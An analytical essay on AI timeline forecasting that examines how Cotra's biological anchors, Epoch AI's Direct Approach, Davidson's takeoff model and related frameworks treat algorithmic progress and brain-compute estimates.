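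His own guess for L was well below 1, at least once engineers had spent a few years making the new algorithm run efficiently. A computer that simulates every neuron has an L of 1 by definition, and it would be odd if nobody could do better. He compared this with a laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, which takes enormously longer than the nanoseconds it needs to multiply them directly. Some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round and round, and a programmer could replace one with a single line of code that computes a sine. Silicon chips are also about ten million times faster than neurons, which allows ways of organising a calculation that no brain could use.

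If Byrnes's assumptions hold, progress offsets the inefficiency suddenly. No affordable amount of compute is enough for this route until somebody discovers the algorithm, and soon afterwards the requirement drops below B. The date then depends on when the discovery happens and how long engineers take to turn it into a product. Byrnes used the history of deep learning as a guide. It took about seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion parameters, in 2019. He guessed three to six years for a new algorithm because much of the existing infrastructure would carry over. He thought it plausible (a probability above 25%) that widely used, industrial-scale systems would follow less than ten years after the discovery, and that training one would cost less than $10 million.

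The lifetime anchor also provides a partial test of the offset argument. Cotra put the cost of 10^24 FLOP in 2019 at about $10 million, which many companies could have paid. Someone who used the uncorrected figure would have expected a transformative model at about that time, and none appeared. The compute was affordable almost as soon as anyone could have made the forecast, so algorithmic progress had no time to cancel the inefficiency of existing methods. Cotra attributed the failure to that inefficiency and Byrnes to the lack of the right algorithm, but on either view the uncorrected forecast was too early.

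### A forecast centred on the brain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate comes closest to the offset argument in practice. They estimated the probability that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they required a running cost below $25 an hour. They started from the computation of a human brain and asked how much more or less the AI of 2043 would need, rather than extrapolating a yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

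Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, about 100,000 to a million times Cotra's central estimate. About three of the extra orders of magnitude come from the complexity of real neurons. One research group needed an artificial network with around 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of a single neuron from the cortex. The other two come from how often computation is counted. Cotra and Carlsmith counted a synapse's computation each time it fires, about once a second, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders held that a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire, and that it could fire about 100 times a second. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning takes about 10^30 FLOP, compared with 10^24 at Cotra's estimate.

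L depends on B. Suppose the methods of some year need 10^30 FLOP. A forecaster who uses Cotra's figure for a lifetime will find them a million times less efficient than the brain, while one who uses 10^30 will find them exactly as efficient. Any error in B therefore carries over into L, and a forecaster can't take L from one source and B from another. The offset argument also gives different dates to people who agree completely about current AI and disagree only about how much computation the brain does.

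Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were very unsure how the AI of 2043 would compare with the brain. They divided the possibilities into eight bands, each an order of magnitude wide, from a ten-thousandth of a brain's computation to ten thousand times as much as a brain's. They gave each band and each of the two tails a probability of 10%. The middle of the distribution is one brain, where the offset argument would put it, because they had no strong reason to expect a miss in one direction more than the other. They don't claim that the errors cancel precisely.

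The width of the distribution matters far more than its middle. They estimated that computing per dollar had improved by about 27% a year, so a tenfold gain would take nearly ten years. An error of one tenfold band therefore changes the cost of computation by about as much as a decade of hardware progress. At 2023 prices, running as much computation as a brain performs would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They expected hardware to improve 10- to 100-fold in the time available, so most of the saving had to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain.

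Combining the two distributions gave them a 16% probability that running costs fall far enough. Adding up the cells of their table shows that all of this probability comes from cases where the AI needs less than a tenth of a brain's computation, and more than nine-tenths of it from cases where the AI needs less than a thousandth. Their forecast of cheap AI therefore depends entirely on AI needing less computation than the brain, so the charge that they use the brain as a limit on what AI can achieve is mistaken.

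A better objection is that the forecast gives too little probability to AI being far more efficient than the brain. If a brain performs 10^20 FLOP/s or more, human vision should take far more computation than any existing vision program uses. Yet programs match people on many perceptual tasks that researchers can measure. Either these programs are already thousands of times more efficient than the visual cortex, or the estimate for the brain is too high. In both cases, the estimate of AI's computing needs in 2043, as a ratio to the brain's, should centre well below one.

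A defender can answer that the goal is nearly all valuable work, and that the tasks on which AI does worst will determine how much computation that takes. Early versions of a technology also tend to be poor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that engineers still struggle to reproduce muscles and photosynthesis. This answer explains why success at vision might not generalise, but it doesn't justify a distribution centred on the brain, because it leaves open how much computation the harder tasks would take.

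### Whether nature is the right standard

*Biological Anchors*, an essay about Cotra's report, gives a plausible reason to expect a miss in each direction, but doesn't put a number on either. Human designers might use computation better than the brain does, because they can do better than the blind chance of evolution, or they might use it worse, because many biological processes are still far beyond human technology.

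The history of flight suggests a different defence of uncorrected natural figures. In the 1890s, a sceptic could have pointed out that birds flapped, steered between branches and soared long distances on very little energy, that machines could not, and that nobody fully understood how birds did it. A simpler forecaster could have looked only at the power engines delivered for their weight, which was improving steadily, and predicted powered flight when it matched that of bird muscle. That forecast would have been about right. The engine in the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane came close to bird muscle on this measure, although the aeroplane was much worse than a bird in most other ways.

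Aeroplanes flew without first becoming as efficient as birds, and their inefficiencies turned out not to matter much. Someone who thinks AI is similar will expect it to arrive soon after developers can train a network the size of a brain for as long as a childhood. The offset argument reaches the same conclusion, but this reasoning doesn't need its premise about timing.

Natural selection also makes organs intricate and efficient even when a cruder design would work, because an animal that wastes energy leaves fewer descendants. The human brain would probably look just as sophisticated even if a simple network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, could do everything it does. Its sophistication is therefore weak evidence that engineers have to match it. To argue convincingly for a long wait, a sceptic has to name a property of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that researchers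 won't find it soon after they have enough compute.

Even the crude design in this example has an L of about 100, since it needs ten times the computation per second for ten times as long. Progress of 3x a year would remove that factor in about four years, so someone who accepts the comparison with flight still needs to make a modest correction.

Data efficiency is the strongest candidate for a property that matters. An aeroplane loses nothing by not flapping its wings. A network that learns slowly can also succeed, but each extra example it needs requires more computation. Dewey approximated training compute as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of data points. By that rule, a network that needs 1,000 times as many examples needs 1,000 times the compute, so the deficiency directly affects L. AI that arrives while compute is still scarce has to learn efficiently, even if a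 later system that uses more compute does not.

Flight is also only one case, and showing whether it is typical would take a survey of other inventions with natural counterparts. In the survey that Cotra used, human products were well behind nature in energy and cost. This is compatible with the history of flight, since an invention can be useful long before it is efficient, but it makes a small L less likely.

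Evolution also did not minimise the quantity that a forecaster cares about. Dewey observed that each additional neuron adds to a brain's weight, size and need for calories, while a species loses no fitness because its brain took a long time to evolve. A longer childhood does have disadvantages, such as more chances to die before having children. A developer can trade a larger network against more training in whatever proportion is cheapest, and has no reason to think that the human proportion is the best one. It would be a coincidence if a brain's computation over a childhood were the least that could produce human abilities.

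Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed some ways that developers might save computation. Computers already have efficient procedures for arithmetic, which takes a person billions of neurons. An AI that answers telephones doesn't need to process sights or smells. Current systems also learn from words and records, which people have already condensed from raw experience. If savings like these are large, AI could become more efficient than nature, and a forecaster who leaves out algorithmic progress could again predict too late a date.

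## Other reasons for leaving algorithmic progress out

A forecaster can set A to 1 without believing that algorithmic progress cancels anything. She may only want a latest date for transformative AI. She may think the rate of progress is too poorly measured to use, or doubt that a rate measured on image classifiers applies to transformative AI. Or she may prefer a model with a single variable.

### A latest date instead of a best guess

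If R is the requirement under the base year's methods, a forecast with A = 1 gives a latest date, because better methods can only lower the requirement. The forecast therefore understates the probability that the system is affordable by any given year. If it gives 40% for 2045, the forecaster can say the probability is at least 40%, but not that AI is unlikely before 2045, because the progress she left out might bring the date much closer.

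Her other inputs also have to be cautious, with R on the high side and C on the low side. If the largest training run grows 3.6x a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it reaches Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^31 in about 14 years without algorithmic progress. At 1.9x a year, it takes about 29 years. If a forecaster assumes the faster rate and budgets then level off, her estimate is no longer a bound, even though leaving out A was safe.

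Leaving out algorithmic progress is riskier when the threshold comes from the brain. A forecaster who compares C(t) with B has left out L as well as A, so her date is an upper bound only if methods need no more compute than the brain by the time B is affordable. Suppose that methods now need 1,000 times B (L = 1,000), this requirement halves every 2.5 years, physical compute grows 4x a year, and B becomes affordable in five years. By then methods will have improved fourfold but will still need 250 times B, so the system will become affordable 3.3 years after the supposed latest date. She can restore the bound by multiplying B by a high estimate of L before setting A to 1.

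People also use "bound" in a looser sense. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's model and still found it useful. He contrasted it with climate models, which try to include every major factor that affects the temperature. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. Developers might struggle to find training data and environments for crucial tasks, or a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience might make the enormous training runs unnecessary. He therefore used the model to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could defend:

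| Transformative AI by | His own probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

Cotra's model includes steady algorithmic progress, so these bounds don't come from setting A to 1. The factors the model omits could make the date earlier or later. The 50% ceiling for 2036 in particular depends on some assumption about how fast algorithms improve.

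### Too little data

In 2020 a forecaster could reasonably have said that there was hardly any evidence about algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on it and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, whose trend line is based on six models. The only other systematic study she knew of was a 2013 survey by Grace of fields such as chess and physics simulation, most of it older than the deep learning boom. Cotra didn't examine the survey in detail, but relied on someone who knew the results and thought they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

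Hernandez and Brown had six comparisons in all. The last column converts their halving times into yearly factors.

| Task | Systems compared | Compute saved | Halving time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, at AlexNet's accuracy | AlexNet and EfficientNet | 44x | 16 months | 1.7x |
| Image classification, at ResNet-50's accuracy | ResNet and EfficientNet | 10x | 17 months | 1.6x |
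| Translation | Seq2Seq and Transformer | 61x | 6 months | 4x |
| Translation | GNMT and Transformer | 9x | 4 months | 8x |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8x | 4 months | 8x |
| Dota, a video game | OpenAI Five and its rerun | 5x | 25 days | over 10,000x |

Hernandez and Brown warned that their figures for Go and Dota cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of one research group. Their main result, a 44x reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, also depends on details of training. Smoothing the schedule by which the learning rate falls often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold. The reduction would have been 30x if AlexNet's developers had stopped training once it was within half a percent of its final accuracy.

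But a forecaster who sets A to 1 is still making an estimate. She is assigning 100% probability to no improvement in methods, although all six comparisons show improvement. A wide distribution would express her ignorance better. Suppose she thinks methods are equally likely to improve by 1.1x, 1.7x or 4x a year. If physical compute grows 4x a year, a million-fold gap then takes 9.3, 7.2 or 5 years to close. With A = 1 it takes 10 years, longer than under any of the rates she considers possible.

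She might answer that R is so uncertain that a little more uncertainty about A makes no difference. Cotra's distribution for R covered 22 orders of magnitude, but her rate of algorithmic progress was a single number. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for such important variables instead of distributions that change over time. Uncertainty about a rate also compounds. A requirement that halves every 2.5 years and one that falls 3x a year differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year and by seven orders of magnitude after twenty.

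There is more evidence now, but it hasn't narrowed the range much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for large language models (LLMs) with halving times of 6 to 8 months, but one of them is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. MIRI, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers the decline in compute needed to match existing capabilities. It forecasts about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Neither interval includes 1x, which would mean no progress.

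### Whether measured progress carries over

Cotra suspected that the measured rates were too high for a transformative model because they came from narrow, well-defined benchmarks that large groups of researchers could optimise directly. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so researchers can't work directly on reducing the compute it needs. They have to make progress through proxies, such as an architecture that reduces the compute needed to train language models and happens to help with a transformative model too. She also thought that halving the compute requirement might take progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

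Algorithmic progress could be much slower if the problems are independent. Suppose language, vision and motor control each account for a third of training compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year for language, 1.7x for vision and not at all for motor control. After five years, language and vision need very little compute, but the total has fallen only 2.8-fold, and it can't fall more than threefold unless motor control improves. The total falls quickly only if the same improvements help with all three.

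Hernandez and Brown thought that most of the gains over AlexNet came from techniques that are not specific to images, such as normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. But they thought these techniques might save little compute on other tasks, including some kinds of reasoning. They studied only tasks on which people already agreed that there had been large progress, so their sample is probably biased towards fast rates.

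A sharper version of the objection appears in the comments on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an essay that projected a 100- to 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency by 2030. One reader argued that once somebody has solved a task, others can work backwards from the solution and train systems for it much faster, but their shortcuts may not help with an unsolved task. Another reader distinguished between doing familiar things more cheaply and exploring new things more cheaply. Only cheaper exploration brings forward a system that nobody has built, and this reader guessed that it made up about half of the measured progress. A note later added to the essay expresses less confidence about algorithmic progress. If half of a 3x yearly gain counts, on a logarithmic scale, A still grows about 1.7x a year, so the objection would justify a large reduction in A's growth but not holding A at 1.

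This objection applies less to the image-classifier result than it seems to. Hernandez and Brown counted the compute for training each network from scratch. Researchers generally tune networks for their final accuracy, and only AlexNet's developers had optimised heavily for AlexNet's level of accuracy. Much of the measured saving in compute was therefore a by-product of work on other goals, which is the kind of indirect progress Cotra thought a transformative model would have to rely on.

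The measured rates might also be too low. Hernandez and Brown argued that efficiency may often improve fastest before anyone has achieved a capability. It could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo needed, or more, to scale up DQN, a 2013 network that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. A study that starts from AlphaGo misses this gain, but a forecast of a system that doesn't exist yet needs to include such gains. The factor of 1,000 is a guess, and the argument is based only on capabilities that researchers eventually achieved.

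Astral Codex Ten also argues that Cotra's main source measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while hard tasks at the frontier still have plenty of room for improvement. By this account, the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. The evidence is mixed. Translation did improve much faster than image classification, but the halving times for AlexNet's and ResNet-50's accuracy were nearly the same, even though ResNet-50's is a harder target. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly factors for capability levels 30, 35 and 40 are about 17x, 26x and 17x. These are all far above the rate for image classifiers, but they don't rise steadily with difficulty.

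Cotra's worry applies to recent progress as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster improvement on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on these areas, where a computer can check answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. But in its essay on software progress, Epoch AI argues that tuning models to benchmarks should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because models generalise to some extent.

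Cotra lowered her rate because of these doubts, and the faster progress since 2020 suggests she should have raised it. But the later rates also come from existing models, so they don't show how quickly the compute requirement for a transformative model is falling. Doubts about transfer justify a lower rate with a wider range. They would justify A = 1 only if a developer with today's methods would need as much compute for such a model as one with the methods of 2020, which is very hard to believe. Setting the rate too low can also be a serious mistake. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reruns Tom Davidson's forecasting model with newer data, has effective compute growing about 12x a year instead of the original 2.5x, partly because of faster algorithmic progress.

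### Predicting capability from compute alone

The simplest forecasting model has no term for algorithms. It predicts the capability of a brain or an artificial network from its net training compute, which is the number of operations per cycle multiplied by the number of cycles over which it learns. The argument for this model is that a simple rule deserves more trust than a complicated one that fits the past no better.

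The supporting evidence is a ranking of brains and artificial networks by compute. By maturity, a honey bee's brain has performed about 10^17 operations, a lizard's 10^19, a cat's 2 × 10^21 and a raven's 2 × 10^22. A human brain reaches about 10^25 by age 30. AlexNet, at 5 × 10^17, ranks just above the bee, and GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, ranks between the raven and the human. More compute goes with more general abilities in both groups. A 2022 forecast, based on extrapolating the growth of the largest training runs, was that AI would become about as capable as a human between 2026 and 2032. The forecast probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, was about 75% by 2032.

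The rule applies only to architectures and learning algorithms that are "sufficiently flexible and efficient". Without this condition it is false. Mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum between 2018 and 2022 took computation equivalent to about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, thousands of times the figure for a human brain, but involved no learning.

The condition makes the forecast depend on algorithms again, because somebody has to invent a sufficiently efficient method before the compute is useful, and the model does not include an estimate of when that will happen. Its author accepted that new algorithms might be necessary, and that AGI had not arrived partly because of a gap between current software and the brain's algorithms. The author expected this gap to close soon after the hardware was ready, because new ideas are easy to come up with and the compute to test them is expensive. The forecast therefore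 relies on the claim that algorithmic gains follow from growth in compute.

Efficiency also matters among methods that meet the condition. The simple model gives GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b the same rating, although gpt-oss-20b is much better. Using effective compute would correct this, but the forecaster would again need an estimate of A.

Critics of the forecast mostly attacked its rankings. PaLM, a Google language model, used 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the figure for a human brain, but one critic thought it was far below human level. The critic also thought Gato, a DeepMind system trained on many different tasks, was less capable than a lizard. The author replied that PaLM should be compared with the language areas of the brain, and placed Gato closer to a raven. The author ranked VPT, a network that learned to play Minecraft partly by imitating videos of people, around a cat. Critics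 suspected that it had memorised common strategies and pointed out that the game is far less varied than the real world.

The rankings are too rough to show whether algorithms matter. They run from a roundworm at 10^11 operations to a human at 10^25, with a lizard and a raven more than three orders of magnitude apart. The author's defence was that the model predicts only a correlation, and that even a weak one counts for a lot in such a simple model. But the model can fit the past well and still be too coarse to predict when AGI will arrive, because a hundredfold improvement in algorithms would be hard to see on this scale, yet it moves the date by 3.3 years when physical compute grows 4x a year.

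### Uses that don't need a rate of progress

When a question is about fixed methods, A should be 1. One example is whether 2020 methods could produce transformative AI at all, given any finite amount of compute and the right data. Another is Dewey's question about what a $100 billion training run could achieve. Better methods could overturn a negative answer to these feasibility questions, but not a positive one. Leaving out algorithmic progress is also defensible when estimating a latest date or a minimum probability, as long as the threshold describes current methods and the other inputs are cautious.

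A median date, however, should be as likely to be too early as too late. If the compute threshold is based on current methods, leaving out algorithmic progress can only make the median later, and it overstates the compute requirement by more each year. A forecaster who publishes a median therefore needs a distribution for the rate of progress, even if the evidence supports only a very wide one.

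## How forecasting models include algorithmic progress

Forecasters can model algorithmic progress by extending its past trend or by modelling the research that produces it. Modelling the research requires more assumptions, but unlike a fixed trend, it can include AI that speeds up its own development.

### A fixed trend with a limit

Cotra's 2020 report models algorithmic progress by extending a trend. Under each of her anchors, the compute requirement halves every two to three and a half years until it has fallen by a set factor, which ranges from 100 to 100,000.

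| Anchor | Halving time | Total improvement allowed | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median in 2100 (FLOP) | Limit reached at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100x | 10^28 | 10^26 | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100x | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000x | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000x | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 2040 |
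| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000x | 10^38 | 10^34 | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000x | 10^41 | 10^36 | 2053 |

The last column shows when each requirement would reach its limit if it kept halving at the stated pace. After that, A stays constant, and only cheaper chips and larger budgets can close the gap between available and required compute. Cotra's median date was about 2052, so by then nearly all the algorithmic progress her model allows has already happened.

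The limits matter even more if progress is fast. At 3x a year, a hundredfold improvement takes just over four years and a thousandfold improvement just over six, so the short-horizon requirement would stop falling in 2024 and the medium-horizon requirement in 2026. Anyone who puts a faster rate into Cotra's model therefore has to reconsider her limits as well.

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time for image classifiers. She also noted that software for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem, had improved at a similar pace, with the time it needed on fixed hardware halving about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. She then lengthened the halving times to between 1.5 and 2.6 times the 16 months for image classifiers, because she doubted that progress on narrow benchmarks would carry over to a transformative model. No data determined these factors. In a passage that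 Astral Codex Ten quotes, she wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that she expected many readers to want different values.

These rates describe steady improvement. Cotra recognised breakthroughs as a different kind of progress that makes a practically impossible training task broadly feasible.

Epoch AI's guide to the report puts the resulting probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. According to the guide, Cotra assumed the price of compute would fall by six orders of magnitude before levelling off, which is more than she allowed for algorithms under any anchor.

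Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long decline in the price of computing, would continue. The model is sensitive to this assumption. In another critic's test, letting hardware improve 864-fold instead of 144-fold before it stalled raised the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 34% to 52%. Nostalgebraist also mentioned briefly that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Cotra had studied this component least, and he thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that he had been wrong about Moore's law but right about the model's weakness, because the rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be its most serious error.

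Other people could get very different dates from the same model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the AI Futures model discussed below, recalled changing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he believed and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why forecasters didn't admit that their intuitions came first, if the method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the reverse. That is a good reason to build a model, but people who disagree about the rate of progress will still disagree about the date.

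Hobbhahn's objection was that Cotra used single values where she should have used distributions. In *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he reran her model with values of his own, including these:

| | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time, algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
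| Halving time, price of compute | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's computation per second, relative to a brain | 10x | 0.3x | 0.1x |
| 10th percentile | about 2032 | about 2025 | before 2025 |
| Median | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

Hobbhahn also changed the weights of the anchors, so faster algorithms account for only part of the 16 years between Cotra's median and his best guess. His halving times were still point estimates, so he allowed for the missing uncertainty by hand in a third set of estimates, with a median of about 2041. In December 2023 he added a note that even his aggressive version now looked too slow.

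Using single values for algorithmic progress distorts the early end of a forecast most. In Cotra's model, all simulated futures with the same anchor have the same algorithmic progress. The model therefore cannot produce futures in which the compute requirement is low and algorithms also improve unusually fast, although the earliest dates should come from those futures.

### A rate drawn from a distribution

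The Direct Approach, a model Epoch AI published in 2023, addresses part of Hobbhahn's objection. It runs the forecast many times, each time drawing new values for the compute requirement, the rate of algorithmic progress, the limit on that progress, and the growth in budgets and hardware. The probability for a given year is the share of runs that meet the crossing condition by that year.

The rate of algorithmic progress is the product of two uncertain numbers. The first is the historical rate in computer vision, which Epoch AI estimated at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. The second is a multiplier for how well that rate transfers to transformative AI, which came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff and has a median of about 0.66. Together they give roughly 1.8x a year, or a halving time of about 14 months. The median multiplier slows progress by a third,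 about as much as the smallest of Cotra's adjustments, but the multiplier's distribution leaves about a one-in-five chance that algorithms for transformative AI improve faster than algorithms for vision did.

The technical appendix gives a faster baseline, centred on 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. The baseline's 80% interval matches an earlier staff poll that Epoch AI stopped using in July 2023, so the appendix is probably out of date.

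Progress slows as it approaches a limit M. If v is the improvement that the trend alone would have produced by some year, then

A = M × (1 − e^(−v/M)).

A is 95% of v when v is a tenth of M, but only 63% when v equals M, after which A barely grows. The median limit is about 160,000x, more than Cotra allowed under any anchor. At 1.8x a year, the trend takes about 20 years to reach it, so the limit has little effect on early dates.

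Each run keeps the same rate of algorithmic progress until it nears the limit. The model therefore includes uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve, as Hobbhahn wanted, but not the possibility that a breakthrough or a shortage of ideas changes the rate during a run.

The compute requirement comes from a scaling law, an equation that uses a language model's size and amount of training data to predict how well it imitates human text. Epoch AI asked how much training compute a model would need to write something like a scientific paper that an expert could not tell from a human's. According to the scaling law, a model's prediction error falls towards a floor as training compute grows. The gap between the error and the floor measures how much the model's text differs from human text. Halving this gap doubles the amount of text that an ideal judge has to read to notice the difference. Epoch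 AI's median estimate was that a human judge needs to read 53 times as much text as an ideal one.

With the scaling law's central values and the best split between model size and data, doubling the text length multiplies the compute required by about 90. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the text length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That uncertainty alone makes the compute requirement vary by about 13 orders of magnitude.

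Epoch AI considered this method a soft upper bound, because training a model to imitate people might not be the most efficient way to automate good reasoning. To get a central estimate, it moved every requirement towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. On a logarithmic scale, each requirement kept five-sevenths of its distance from that point, so 10^32 FLOP became 10^30, and 10^39 became 10^35. Epoch AI separately lowered the probability of small requirements, because nobody had produced transformative AI with 10^25 FLOP.

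The downward shift may count some algorithmic progress twice. Finding a more efficient way to automate reasoning would be algorithmic progress, which A already covers. For a requirement of 10^32 FLOP, the shift equals about seven and a half years of progress at the median rate. The two corrections are compatible if A covers only the reduction in compute needed to imitate people equally well, and the shift covers the chance that AI doesn't need to imitate people so closely. This reading is reasonable because A's baseline comes from networks that reach a fixed level of performance, but the five-sevenths figure is still a guess.

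The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as what well-informed extrapolation would produce and did not endorse them as its overall view.

### Progress as the product of research

A trend with a fixed halving time predicts the same rate of progress even if investment in AI research triples or AI systems start to do the research. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) instead made progress depend on research spending. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of A.

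This rule has diminishing returns. If the world has spent $4 billion and keeps spending $1 billion a year, the total takes four years to double, then another eight, then sixteen. Each doubling multiplies A by about 2.4, so at constant spending A's yearly growth rate keeps falling. A grows at a steady rate only if spending rises exponentially. Davidson expected total spending to grow by about 25% a year once investors "wake up" to what AI could earn. A would then grow about 31% a year and double every 2.2 years.

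*GATE* has a more general version of the rule. In the notation used here,

(growth rate of A) = θ × A^(−φ) × I^λ,

where I is current investment in software research and θ sets the overall productivity of that research. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress. If φ is positive, researchers have already found the easy improvements and further ones take more work. If it is negative, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. When λ is below 1, doubling the budget less than doubles the rate of discovery, for example because research groups duplicate each other's work. If investment grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/φ times as fast.

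Davidson's rule is the case in which λ is 1 and φ is 0.8, if one ignores duplicated work. If investment doubles once and stays at the new level, the growth rate of A doubles immediately, then falls back to its old value by the time A has risen by a factor of 2.4. Investment therefore has to keep growing to keep progress fast.

AI can supply that growth. In Davidson's model, a larger effective training run lets AI perform more tasks, including research tasks. In his best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a run of 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them after 10^36. When AI takes over half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the work done in a year. With many AI workers, the gain could be up to eightfold, although the tasks left to people become a bottleneck. Faster research raises A, which makes the next training run more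 effective and lets AI take over more tasks. Davidson estimated that automation shortens the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5, from twelve years to about five in his best-guess scenario.

Progress could even accelerate without new chips. Suppose AI does all the research and doubling A lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. Investment in the equation is then proportional to A. With φ at 0.8, the growth rate of A rises as A^0.2, and each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. Each doubling would instead take longer than the last if φ were above 1. Davidson's full model weakens this effect because researchers also need physical compute for experiments, and better algorithms don't provide more of it.

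Davidson's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043. With the same distribution of training requirements, Cotra's framework gives 2053. Davidson attributed only part of this difference to AI improving itself, which is the explanation Astral Codex Ten gives. He also expected developers to spend more on the largest training run, and he allowed them to reach full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of compute to run AI systems that were not yet fully capable. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical summary of his model, reports a median of 2045, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

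Nostalgebraist's complaint applies to this model too. It is far more complex than Cotra's, but one of its most important numbers, the figure of 1.25, has the same weak basis. Davidson derived it from an assumed rate of progress, combining a doubling time of 2.5 years from Cotra's framework with a shaky estimate of how fast research spending had grown. He noted that most measurements suggested a doubling time of one to two years. If algorithms had doubled in efficiency every year with the same growth in spending, each doubling of total spending would have produced about 3.1 doublings of A instead of 1.25. In the example with fixed hardware, each doubling would then take 62% as long as the last instead of 87%. Davidson estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring the date forward by two to five years.

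*GATE* also makes research spending respond to its likely returns. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, computing equipment, research and other investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance what AI will be able to do and invests early because the returns are so large. Real investors don't know this, and they may spend too little on research when much of the benefit goes to others. *GATE* has optional settings to account for both problems. It also usefully distinguishes hardware from software, because a better algorithm makes every chip already in use more productive, while a better chip design helps only new purchases.

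### Automated research and measured task length

Cotra and Davidson derived their requirements from brains and evolution, while AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of the longest programming tasks it can complete without failing too often, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Time horizons have been growing roughly exponentially. AI Futures Project guessed how long the horizon would have to be before AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, then extended the trend to estimate how much effective compute that would take.

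This makes the forecast less sensitive to the historical rate of algorithmic progress. A forecaster who underestimates that rate will underestimate both the effective compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon and the future growth of effective compute, and the two errors cancel. The errors no longer cancel if budgets level off or AI speeds up the research.

To model such changes, AI Futures Project made software progress depend on coding by people and AI, compute for experiments, and research taste, which is the skill of choosing experiments worth running and learning from the results. In the model, coding is the first of these to be fully automated. After that, faster coding helps less and less because experiment compute is scarce, and further acceleration depends mainly on better taste. In most of the simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AI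 with broadly human abilities.

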